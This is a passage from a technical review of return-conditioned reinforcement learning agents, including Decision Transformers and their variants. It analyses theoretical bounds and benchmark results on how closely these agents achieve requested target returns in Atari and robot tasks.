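Six of the 16 possible episodes earn exactly 2 points. Half of those six begin with a press, so the ideal agent presses at the first step with probability 1/2. If it does, it needs 1 more point in three steps, and it presses next with probability 1/3. Its probability of pressing is always the number of points it still needs divided by the number of steps left. It therefore stops pressing after its second point, and it always presses when the steps left equal the points it still needs. The agent earns exactly 2 points in every episode, although the recorded player did so in 37.5% of episodes.

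The agent presses, waits, waits and presses with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6, which is also this sequence's share of the six recorded ways to earn 2 points. The fractions cancel in the same way in any deterministic environment, so the ideal agent replays whole recorded episodes that earned the target, in the proportions in which they occur.

### The bound and its three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extend this argument to environments with a little chance in them. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode of $H$ steps earns at most $H$ points, and they set three conditions:

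- Coverage. From every starting state, the recorded agent earned exactly the target with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
- Near-determinism. In every state and for every action, there is a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$ (not to be confused with the tolerance of a hit rate). The starting state may vary freely.
- Consistency. After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received. The usual return-to-go satisfies this condition, but the cap that Srivastava and colleagues put on it in LunarLander does not.

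Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2$$

where $f(s_1)$ is the target in starting state $s_1$ and $J(\pi_f)$ is the agent's expected return. With one target for all starting states, the left side is simply the target minus the expected return.

The term $1/\alpha_f$ appears because the agent imitates episodes that reached the target by luck. An unusual event occurs in an episode with probability at most $\epsilon H$. If the recorded agent earned the target with probability $\alpha_f$, then up to a fraction $\epsilon H/\alpha_f$ of those successes may have depended on an unusual event. The ideal agent imitates the actions in these episodes too, and those actions may well miss the target under ordinary conditions. Unusual events in the agent's own episodes add another $2\epsilon H$ in the proof. A miss falls short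 of the target by at most $H$ points, so multiplying the sum by $H$ gives the bound.

In a fully deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, so the bound is zero for every target with any coverage at all. It weakens very quickly once there is some chance. The following table gives the bound as a percentage of the maximum return, if one step in 10,000 turns out unusually:

| Steps in an episode | Coverage 10% | Coverage 1% | Coverage 0.1% |
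|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 10.2% | 100.2% |
| 100 | 12% | 102% | 1,002% |
| 1,000 | 120% | 1,020% | 10,020% |

An agent can't fall short by more than the whole target, so a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. With 10% coverage and episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 5% of the maximum only if at most one step in 240,000 has an unusual outcome.

Neither of the main test beds fits the theorem well. In the Atari recordings of Agarwal and colleagues, the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so $\epsilon$ is 0.25, and the bound exceeds the maximum return even in a two-step episode with full coverage. The halfcheetah simulator is deterministic, which would make the bound zero, but its returns are continuous, so the coverage of any exact return is effectively zero.

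### Overshooting, and what follows for lower targets

As stated, the bound limits only how far the agent falls short. If the expected return is above the target, the left side is negative, so the inequality holds no matter how large the overshoot is. The Constant agent from the invented examples, which always scores 50, would satisfy it for every target up to 50. If rewards are never negative, every agent would satisfy it at a target of 0.

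The proof supports a stronger result. At the decisive step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues charge the full $H$ points for any return that differs from the target, in either direction. Writing $X$ for the return of one episode and $g$ for a fixed target, the same steps lead to

$$P(X \ne g) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lvert X-g\rvert \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2$$

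The paper contains neither inequality, but both follow from its argument. They are much closer to what a user of intermediate targets needs because they cover overshooting and apply to single episodes as well as averages.

The guarantee depends on how rare the target is in the data, not on whether it is high or low. Suppose an environment has 100 steps and a one-in-10,000 chance of an unusual step. If 45% of the recorded episodes reached the target, the ideal agent misses it at most 4.2% of the time. If the target lies between two such common levels and only 1% of episodes reached it, the guarantee rules out no miss rate. Agents that collapse to the modes of their data would be expected to show this pattern, but the lack of a useful guarantee doesn't prove that they collapse, because an agent may still hit a rare target.

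Two of the paper's corollaries compare the agent with the best possible policy, so they concern only high reward. Its experiments also concern only high reward. In halfcheetah, for instance, the researchers tried Decision Transformers with targets of 12,000, 9,000 and 6,000 and reported the best performance, not the distance from each target.

### What finite data add

A real agent learns from a limited dataset, so it differs from the ideal one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained agent's expected return falls below the ideal agent's by at most a constant multiple of

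$$\frac{H^2\,C_f}{\alpha_f}\,(D + A)$$

where $D$ depends on the amount of data and $A$ on the model:

$$D = c^{1/2}\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = \epsilon_{\text{approx}}^{1/2}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. $C_f$ limits how much more often the ideal agent visits any state than the recorded agent did, and $c$ limits how far apart the model's log-probabilities can be. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error of the best policy the model can represent, which more data cannot remove. Coverage must now also hold throughout the episode, so from every state the agent reaches, recorded episodes must have earned the remaining amount. This limit again concerns falling short of the target, but the proof measures how differently the two agents visit states, so its argument also applies to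 overshooting.

Because of the fourth root, halving $D$ takes 16 times as much data. A target with a tenth of the coverage would need 10,000 times as much for the same guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that training minimises one measure of distance between policies while the return depends on another, and converting between them introduces a square root. They do not know whether the rate is the best possible, so real agents may need far less data. Yang and Zhang restate the result without its coverage and noise terms, and use $|\Pi|$ to argue that excluding non-monotone policies should reduce the gap.

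A return-conditioned agent learns from the totals of whole episodes, so coverage can be tiny even when the individual rewards that make up a total are common. In a deterministic example with four states, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the recorded agent earns $k$ points with probability at most $0.5 \times 0.25^k$, for any whole number $k$ from 1 to half the episode length. That is at most about one episode in 2,000 for 5 points and one in 2 million for 10.

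### Targets that no policy can meet

Let $L$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest expected returns that any policy can achieve in a given environment. No policy can meet a target outside this range on average. An agent can meet any target $g$ inside it on average by choosing at random before each episode, following the policy that achieves $M$ with probability $(g-L)/(M-L)$ and the one that achieves $L$ otherwise.

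A target can be infeasible even if some episodes in the data reached it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with a single action, which earns 1 point with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Some recorded episodes earned 1 point, but every policy has an expected return of $\epsilon$, so an agent asked for 1 falls short by $1-\epsilon$ on average. Their upper bound on this shortfall is $1+2\epsilon$, which is close to the actual value when $\epsilon$ is small.

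Feasibility on average may also be of little use to someone who cares about a single episode. Suppose an episode is one choice between a left path that earns 20 and a right path that earns 80, and the user asks for 50. An agent can average 50 only by mixing the two paths, for example by tossing a fair coin. Like the Gambling agent, it then misses the target in every episode, here by 30 points. The theorem does not apply to this target either, because no recorded episode earned 50, so the ideal agent's formula divides zero by zero.

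The situation improves if the choice recurs. With ten forks in a row, each paying 2 or 8, an agent can take each path five times and earn exactly 50. Whether it learns to do so depends on who produced the data:

- If the recorded player tossed a coin at every fork, about 25% of the episodes earned 50. The ideal agent hits the target every time, just as it does in the button game.
- If one recorded player always took the 2s and another always took the 8s, no episode earned 50. The target is feasible, and the data contain every move it requires, but never in one episode.

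In the second case the agent would have to join parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. D4RL's medium-expert data resemble the second case. A robot could presumably earn an in-between return by running at the expert's speed for part of the episode and at the medium agent's speed for the rest, but few if any episodes in the data would show this.

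### Later theory: continuous returns

The problem with continuous returns has a partial solution in a paper on safety. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive two targets, one for the reward and one for a safety cost, which is the sum of penalties over an episode. They replace the probability of earning exactly the target with a probability density, which can be positive even when no two returns are identical. For a pair of targets $z$ and $n$ recorded episodes, they show that

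$$J(\pi_z) - z = \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,F(z) + \text{remainder}$$

where $J(\pi_z)$ is the pair of expected returns and $F$ is a random function with mean zero, smooth under suitable conditions. The remainder is at most a small bias plus a term that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This result covers both overshooting a target and falling short of it. When $F$ is smooth, neighbouring targets have similar errors, so the response curve should vary gradually around the diagonal rather than in steps. However, the conditions exclude the hardest intermediate targets. The data must have positive density at the target, and this density must change little between neighbouring targets, which is unlikely in a gap between two sharp peaks. The environment must also be nearly deterministic. The result describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no usable figure for a particular dataset. With 1,000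 episodes of 1,000 steps, the factor $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ is about 31,600, while the maximum return is 1,000, so the result is informative only if $F$ is small enough to offset this factor.

Wachi and colleagues gave a Decision Transformer a cost target of 20 in nine robot tasks, and it missed in both directions. Its average cost was 2.23 times the target in a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, and 0.01 times the target in one based on walker2d. Infeasible requests could explain part of this, because they also asked for the highest reward in the dataset, and perhaps no policy could meet both targets. To correct the misses, they run the agent at various targets, fit a statistical model to the response, and choose the input that produces the desired result. For the circling robot, this reduced the cost to 0.77 times the target, with a slightly lower reward.

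### Later theory: higher returns

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same kind of agent but is less relevant to intermediate targets. It addresses the lack of stitching by dropping the consistency condition. At every step, the agent looks up the highest return that any recorded episode went on to earn from the current state, and uses it as the return-to-go. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much on average as any policy that subtracts rewards in the usual way. The argument is safe only in deterministic environments, because elsewhere the highest recorded return may have been due to luck. More importantly, a user who wants a middling score cannot ask for one, because the agent sets its own target at every step.

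Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies agents that imitate only the actions from successful episodes. Russo proves that such an agent, if it learns perfectly, succeeds at least as often as the agent that produced the data. It makes the largest estimated improvement possible within a certain distance of the recorded behaviour. The data determine that distance through action-influence, Russo's term for how much the chance of success varies between the actions the recorded agent might take. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agent chose them equally often, imitating successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

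When Russo applies this to returns, success means exceeding a threshold, so an overshoot counts as a success and the results concern only high reward. But the central theorem works for any definition of success, including "earned exactly the target". With that definition and discrete returns, the success rate is the hit rate, and the ideal return-conditioned agent is the one Russo analyses. Its hit rate is therefore never lower than the share of recorded episodes that earned the target, however random the environment is. This guarantee is weak for rare targets (if 1% of the episodes hit, the agent hits at least 1% of the time), but it holds in noisy games where the 2022 bound guarantees nothing.

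Action-influence also suggests why real agents might have trouble with targets close to their usual return. Suppose the button game has 1,000 steps and the recorded player again tosses a fair coin. An ideal agent asked for 510 points presses at the first step with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, adjusts as it goes, and finishes on exactly 510. A trained network that did not learn such small differences in probability would average about 500 whatever the user asked for.

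## The first response curves, 2019 to 2022

Researchers drew the first response curves before any of this theory existed. They wrote their papers mainly to show that the new kind of agent could earn high scores. The curves were side experiments, and the researchers judged most of them by eye.

### LunarLander and the training seed

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a LunarLander agent followed the target return in its command. The agent had trained on only the best 600 episodes so far, so it might have learned one skilled policy and ignored the target. They gave the trained agent a range of target returns and averaged the return it achieved over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between the target and the mean achieved return was about 0.98. They concluded that the agent had "remembered" from early training how to earn lower returns.

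A correlation that high practically rules out an agent that ignores its target, but it leaves open how many levels of performance the agent has. Suppose an agent rounds every request to the nearest of $L$ evenly spaced levels. On a fine, even grid of targets, its correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{L^2}}$$

A staircase with only five levels already gives $r = 0.98$. A reader would see the steps in the plot but could not detect them from the coefficient.

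The paper's appendix adds curves for randomly selected agents. Several of these agents earned returns close to their targets, both in LunarLander and in a version that withholds all reward until the last step of the episode. But one agent trained on the delayed-reward version earned more than 200 points, the average at which LunarLander counts as solved, for most targets, and earned less only when the target was very low. It differed from one of the agents that followed their targets only in its training seed. Srivastava and colleagues describe such failures as occasional but do not report how many of their 20 training runs had them. A developer who trains a single agent therefore has to plot its curve to find out whether it follows its targets.

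Tracking failed differently in TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns one point for every step it survives. According to Srivastava and colleagues, returns below 200 are impossible there, and high average returns are progressively harder to reach. Higher targets made the agent's games vary more in length but did not make them longer on average. The added variation is visible only because the error bars show the spread across 100 episodes of one trained agent.

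Commands to these agents also contain a duration, so a tester who changes the target return has to decide how to set the duration. In TakeCover the two numbers are equal because each step earns a point. For LunarLander, Srivastava and colleagues used the duration from the end of training for every target. Some of their commands may therefore have combined a return and a duration that never occurred together in a recorded episode, which could explain part of the trouble with low targets.

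### Heat maps of mostly high targets

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently developed nearly the same method. To test whether their agents achieve the return they are given, they plotted a heat map of how often each target return occurred with each achieved return after about 2,000 rounds of training. They judged target and achieved returns "similar enough" but gave no numbers. One advantage of a heat map over a curve of averages is that it shows single episodes. The Gambling agent from the invented examples, whose average return always matches the target, would appear as two horizontal bands instead of a diagonal.

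The weakness of the test is the choice of targets. Kumar and colleagues drew them from the same distribution that their training program used to push the agent towards higher returns. In its ideal form, this distribution is

$$p_{\text{target}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(Z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Z}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a return and a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger preference for high ones. If the returns in the data follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the targets follow a bell curve of the same width with mean $m + s^2/\beta$. With a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and $\beta = 5$, for example, the targets centre on 70, and only about 2% of them are below the average of the data. In practice, Kumar and colleagues used an approximation with the same preference. The heat map is therefore weak evidence about low and middling requests. When they measured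 performance, they used a single target, one standard deviation above the mean of the target distribution.

In a later version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues point out another problem with Kumar and colleagues' method, which labels each recorded action with the reward still to come but keeps the target fixed for the whole episode when the agent runs. Ignoring the discount that Kumar and colleagues apply to later rewards, in a 100-step game that pays one point per step, the training label at step 91 is 10, while an agent asked for 100 still receives 100 as its target. This breaks the consistency condition that Brandfonbrener and colleagues later needed for their bound.

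Kumar and colleagues also trained agents on advantages instead of returns. The advantage of an action is how much more it earns than the agent would usually earn from the same state. These agents scored higher on every benchmark task, but a user can't ask them for a score, because the training program draws a new target advantage at every step. Kumar and colleagues judged the heat map for advantages similar enough too. Levine has since reported, with Zhou, that simple agents of this type often miss the requested advantage and that their actions frequently fall below it (Zhou and Levine, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*).

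Both 2019 papers found that feeding the target into an ordinary network alongside the state was not enough. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results that way. Both groups switched to networks that multiply the target's signal by the state's, which makes the target harder to ignore.

### The Decision Transformer's curves

Chen and colleagues published the best-known early curves in 2021. They varied the target over a wide range, on Atari games and on the medium-replay robot datasets, and plotted the average achieved return beside a diagonal marking where it would equal the target. They reported that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and that the agent matched its targets almost perfectly on some, naming Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d. In Seaquest they set targets above the best episode in the data and concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.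 That conclusion depends on the returns the agent achieved at those targets, which they do not state in the text.

The robot data in this test were favourable because medium-replay returns cover a wide range. The figure leaves out the medium-expert datasets, whose returns have two peaks. Collapse of the achieved returns to those peaks would be easiest to see there.

Chen and colleagues' main results contain another check on responsiveness, though they did not present it as one. For each Atari game they also trained the same network without a target, so that it simply imitated the recorded play. Scores are on their human-normalised scale:

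| Game | With a high target | Without a target |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 |

In Breakout the target nearly doubled the average score, although scores varied widely between the three training seeds. In Qbert it made no visible difference, so it seems to have had little influence at the upper end. The Qbert curve could still have a high correlation if low targets lowered the score even slightly. Tanaka and colleagues, who later measured the errors, concluded more broadly that the target hardly influences the Decision Transformer's actions at all.

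### Asking for more or less than a return

Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) changed the form of the request in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their commands contain a return, a time limit and a relation, so a user can ask for less than 50 points, exactly 50 or more than 50. To create training examples, the program pairs recorded episodes at random, then uses one episode's return as the stated value and the comparison between the two returns as the relation.

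Their simplest test was a game with six levers, in which pulling lever $i$ earns $i$ points. Over ten training runs, agents mostly chose lever $i$ when asked for exactly $i$ points. When asked for less than $i$, they favoured lever $i-1$, the best one allowed, and when asked for more than $i$, they favoured lever 6.

The second test was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each step the pole stays up. Over 30 training runs, "exactly" commands produced returns that roughly matched the request but fell slightly short at the high end. "More than" commands produced returns just above the stated value for most of the range. "Less than" commands always produced returns far below the stated value, whereas in the lever game they had produced returns close to it.

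Ashley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data. In the lever game, the agent's memory holds only 100 episodes, and the rising demands during training fill it with high returns. In CartPole, the memory is unlimited, so the poor early episodes stay in it. A relation allows a range of returns, and where the agent ends up in that range seems to depend on the data.

Relative commands are also easier to satisfy than targets. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 6 obeys every "more than" command without varying its performance. A user who wants an intermediate return also could not ask for "more than 40 and less than 60", because each command can contain only one relation. Of the three kinds of command, only "exactly" tests whether an agent can meet an intermediate target.

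### How the highest return became the usual request

None of these four papers gives a calibration error or a hit rate. What they do give varies:

| Paper | Targets | Correlation | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | a range of returns | about 0.98 for one agent | standard deviation between episodes |
| Kumar and colleagues | random draws favouring high returns | none | single episodes, in a heat map |
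| Chen and colleagues | a wide range of returns | "highly correlated", without a figure | none stated in the text |
| Ashley and colleagues | a range of returns with three relations | none | standard deviation, for 30 training runs together |

Most researchers had no reason to fill these gaps, because they wanted to compare the new agents' best scores with those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues say they steered training towards high returns partly to make this comparison possible. Chen and colleagues' main tables contain one high score per dataset.

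A user who only wants a high score may not need the target. Chen and colleagues also trained imitators without a target on only the best tenth of the data. Averaged over eight robot datasets, these did about as well as the Decision Transformer, though they did much worse on the small Atari datasets. In the robot tasks, the target adds the ability to ask for a lower score, which the main tables do not measure.

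The next step was to take the target out of the user's hands. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model to play 41 Atari games from recordings of both poor and skilled play. Choosing a good target by hand for each game would be laborious, so the model predicts how likely each return $R$ is in the current situation, and the program then tilts that prediction towards high returns:

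$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

The program draws the target from the tilted distribution, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tilt. Returns run from −20 to 100 on a simplified scale shared by all games. Suppose the model assigns a return of 20 ten times the probability of a return of 80. With $\kappa = 10$, the tilt multiplies the odds of 80 over 20 by $e^5$, or about 148, so the program draws 80 about 15 times as often as 20. Kumar and colleagues used the same exponential form in 2019. Lee and colleagues scored the model by its performance relative to humans across all games. They could not have scored it against a user's target, because the user doesn't set one in this procedure.

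Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that this procedure can set target returns that no recorded episode reached. In two games they examined, it might draw targets between 60 and 100, although the data contain no returns in that range. For each game, they replaced the exponential with the fraction of recorded episodes at a given return that came from the last 10% of the recorded agent's training. They also compared the model's predicted returns over the first 20 steps with the returns in the data, and relied more on the data the more the two differed.

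The model stayed the same, so any difference in score had to come from the targets or from chance. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the average of the middle half of the scores from 39 games rose from 1.35 to 1.73. Performance improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four.

These results are indirect evidence about responsiveness. In Krull, the same network averaged from −0.29 to 6.38 over 50 episodes, depending on which of five methods chose its targets. In Boxing, all five methods gave averages between 7.58 and 7.68, either because the agent ignores its target there or because the methods chose similar targets. The overall gain also suggests that in some games the response curve bends downwards beyond the range of the data, so that a lower target earns a higher return. Tatematsu and Wachi did not plot achieved against target returns, so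 their results can't settle either point.

Tatematsu and Wachi cite the strong correlation between requested and achieved returns in Chen and colleagues' paper, published four years earlier. They add that minor changes to their own method would produce medium-level play, but they leave this to future work. The changes would presumably involve counting episodes from the middle of the recorded agent's training instead of the end.

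## Benchmark comparisons that score the error

Two later studies measured how far agents' returns were from their targets, and each compared a new agent designed to reduce this error with older ones. Tanaka and colleagues built the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT), which processes the target separately from the states and actions to give it more influence. They released a preprint in 2024 and a revised version with many more experiments in 2025. Yang and Zhang built Q-ALIGN DT around their monotonicity constraint on estimated values. Both papers appear in the listings for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both studies also test the original Decision Transformer (DT) and Decision ConvFormer (DC), which replaces the transformer's attention with convolution.

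The two studies found very different errors on halfcheetah, where Chen and colleagues had reported in 2021 that DT matched its targets almost perfectly. On the medium-replay data, DT's error is 7.2 in one study and 30.9 in the other, while RADT's is 1.8 in one and 50.2 in the other. The choice of targets can explain the gap for DT, but probably not all of it for RADT.

### Seven targets within the range of the data

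For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues spaced seven targets evenly between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded episodes' returns. The lowest target counts as 0 and the highest as 100. With three training seeds and 100 episodes per target, each agent played 2,100 episodes per robot dataset. The table gives the mean absolute error over the seven targets. An agent that ignores its target has an error of at least 28.6. StARformer is another variant of DT, which first combines the information within each time step.

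| Dataset | DT | StARformer | DC | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 23.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 12.2 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| ant, medium-expert | 22.0 | 23.1 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 17.0 | 18.3 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 12.9 | 12.1 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
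| walker2d, medium-expert | 17.2 | 23.3 | 17.1 | 11.0 |
| ant, medium | 37.3 | 32.8 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 36.9 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| hopper, medium | 16.3 | 14.8 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| walker2d, medium | 23.6 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 10.8 |

RADT has the lowest error in every row. Averaged over the four robots, it cuts DT's error by 73% on medium-replay, 48% on medium-expert and 30% on medium. The medium-replay data contain a wide range of returns, so an agent that attends more to its target has more to learn from.

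On halfcheetah-medium, RADT leads DT by 0.6 points, with standard errors of 4.4 and 2.8, so the result is a tie. Tanaka and colleagues also report in their appendix that this is the only task where RADT is not closer to the target. All four agents would have done better there by always earning the middle return. On ant-medium, only RADT's error is below 28.6, and by less than one standard error. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the results on these two datasets to their extremely uneven returns. The errors on halfcheetah-medium are also larger because the scale is fitted to that dataset's narrow range of returns.

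Tanaka and colleagues also plotted achieved against target returns and found several curves that stay constant whatever the target, including those of DT on ant-medium-replay, StARformer on walker2d, and both DC and StARformer on ant-medium-expert. They believe that these models overfit to the returns where the data are concentrated, which would be a collapse to a single mode. But according to the error table, some of these curves must rise somewhere, perhaps only at one end. A completely flat curve would have an error of at least 28.6, whereas DT's error on ant-medium-replay is 23.2, and those of DC and StARformer on ant-medium-expert are 24.9 and 23.1.

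StARformer's results also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, its returns on medium-replay data converged to about 66.7 in hopper and 100 in halfcheetah regardless of the target. Constant returns at those levels would give errors of 31 and 50. The revised table lists errors of 14.3 and 23.0, so StARformer did respond to its targets in the revised experiment. That experiment used 100 episodes per target instead of 20, but more episodes would not make returns rise with the target, so the difference more likely comes from the trained agents.

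### How much Qbert contributes to the Atari result

Tanaka and colleagues used the same seven-target grid for four Atari games, with ten episodes per target for each of the three trained copies.

| Game | DT | StARformer | DC | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 21.8 | 28.8 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 176.5 | 192.7 | 40.7 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 71.0 | 49.6 | 21.0 |

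In Pong, the difference between RADT and StARformer is within the noise, but StARformer is more accurate at the three highest targets. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to StARformer's stronger image encoder, the part of the network that processes the screen image.

DT's error of 184 on Qbert is strangely high. All the targets lie between 0 and 100, so an agent that always earned the same return in that range would have an error of at most 50. DT's returns must have been mostly far outside the range, and presumably far above it, since a Qbert score can't be negative. If every episode scored above 100, DT's average would be about 234, more than twice the highest target. RADT's error of 40.7 is much lower but still worse than the 28.6 of an agent that always earns the middle return, so having a lower error than DT in this game is not evidence that RADT meets its targets.

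Tanaka and colleagues report the overall improvement over DT as 54.9% for the robots and 34.4% for Atari in the introduction, but as 44.6% and 65.5% in the results section. The tables support the results section, since their averages give reductions of about 45% and 69%. The introduction's figures are close to the share of DT's error that remains. The corresponding sentence in the 2024 version gave the remaining share (39.7% and 29.8%), so the later introduction may do the same.

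The 65.5% figure depends heavily on Qbert. Summed over the four games, RADT's errors are 184.8 points lower than DT's, and Qbert accounts for 143.4 of those points, or 78%. Without Qbert, the reduction is 49%, similar to the reduction on the robots, and it varies little between games (45% in Breakout, 49% in Pong and 51% in Seaquest). DT's Qbert error has a standard error of 137 across the three seeds, so one unusual training run could have changed the 65.5% figure a lot. It is therefore more accurate to say that RADT reduces DT's error on Atari by about half than by about two thirds.

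### A target every 100 points of return

Yang and Zhang used a much finer and wider grid, with a target every 100 points of raw return, and ran 30 episodes at each target. They then converted the average return at each target to the D4RL scale and computed the root mean squared error over all targets. The published figures are averages over five training seeds.

The grid of targets covers the whole D4RL scale from 0 to 100 for every dataset, with about 33 targets for hopper, 46 for walker2d and 125 for halfcheetah. Their appendix describes the grid's limits as the minimum and maximum return in each dataset, but the limits it lists are the same for all datasets of a robot and equal the D4RL reference returns for random and expert policies.

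An agent that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9 on this scale. QT and QCS are agents trained to favour actions with high estimated value.

| Dataset | DT | DC | RADT | QT | QCS | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 28.7 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 6.4 |
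| halfcheetah, medium | 29.2 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 |
| hopper, medium | 16.1 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 8.4 |
| walker2d, medium | 30.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 6.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 44.0 | 1.2 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 11.7 |
| walker2d, medium-expert | 18.9 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 48.4 | 6.8 |
| Published mean | 21.4 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 9.0 |

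Q-ALIGN DT has half the average error of the next best agent and the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets. Its error is higher than RADT's on hopper-medium-replay (10.1 against 6.5) and hopper-medium-expert (11.7 against 8.2). On hopper-medium-replay, its error is barely lower than the original DT's, with a standard error of 1.2.

The average also ranks DC ahead of RADT, but only because of one number in the halfcheetah-medium-replay row. Without that row, RADT averages 14.4 and DC 16.5.

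### How much of the halfcheetah error comes from the grid

More than half of the halfcheetah grid lies above the best episode in the medium and medium-replay data. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much error this alone produces. Suppose the targets fill the range from 0 to 100 evenly and the agent's highest score is $100c$. If it hits every target up to this ceiling and stays at the ceiling for higher targets, its root mean squared error is

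$$E_{\text{follow}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{(1-c)^3}{3}}$$

If it instead earns $100c$ whatever the target, the targets below the ceiling add to the error as well:

$$E_{\text{flat}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{c^3+(1-c)^3}{3}}$$

The best recorded episode in halfcheetah-medium-replay scored 42. With $c = 0.42$, an agent that follows every target it can reach has an error of 25.5, only 4.5 points better than the 30.0 of an agent that ignores its target. On Tanaka and colleagues' grid, whose targets all lie within the range of the data, the first agent would have an error near zero and the second at least 28.6.

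The next table shows the results of applying both formulas to each agent's highest reported score. The scores come from Yang and Zhang, except RADT's 42.8, which comes from Tanaka and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because Yang and Zhang copied most of the older agents' scores from the original publications but retrained the agents to measure the errors.

| Dataset | Agent | Highest score | Error if it follows targets up to that score | Error if it always earns that score | Measured error |
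|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | DT | 36.6 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| medium-replay | DC | 41.3 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| medium-replay | RADT | 41.3 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| medium-replay | QT | 48.9 | 21.1 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| medium-replay | QCS | 54.1 | 18.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| medium-replay | Q-ALIGN DT | 57.1 | 16.2 | 29.7 | 17.8 |
| medium | DT | 42.6 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| medium | DC | 43.0 | 24.8 | 29.7 | 28.9 |
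| medium | RADT | 42.8 | 25.0 | 29.8 | 25.2 |
| medium | QT | 51.4 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| medium | QCS | 59.0 | 15.2 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| medium | Q-ALIGN DT | 65.3 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

Most of DT's error of 30.9 on medium-replay data is unavoidable on this grid. The error is therefore compatible with the good match in 2021 and with the 7.2 that Tanaka and colleagues measured, which is roughly 3 points on the D4RL scale, but it doesn't confirm either result. It also can't show whether Yang and Zhang's DT followed its low targets. Their DT scored 38.9 at the end of training. A flat curve at that score would give an error of 30.9, and a curve that followed every target up to 34 and then levelled off would give 31.0. Yang and Zhang describe the halfcheetah curves as showing almost no sensitivity to the target, which suggests that their DT's curve was closer to the flat one.

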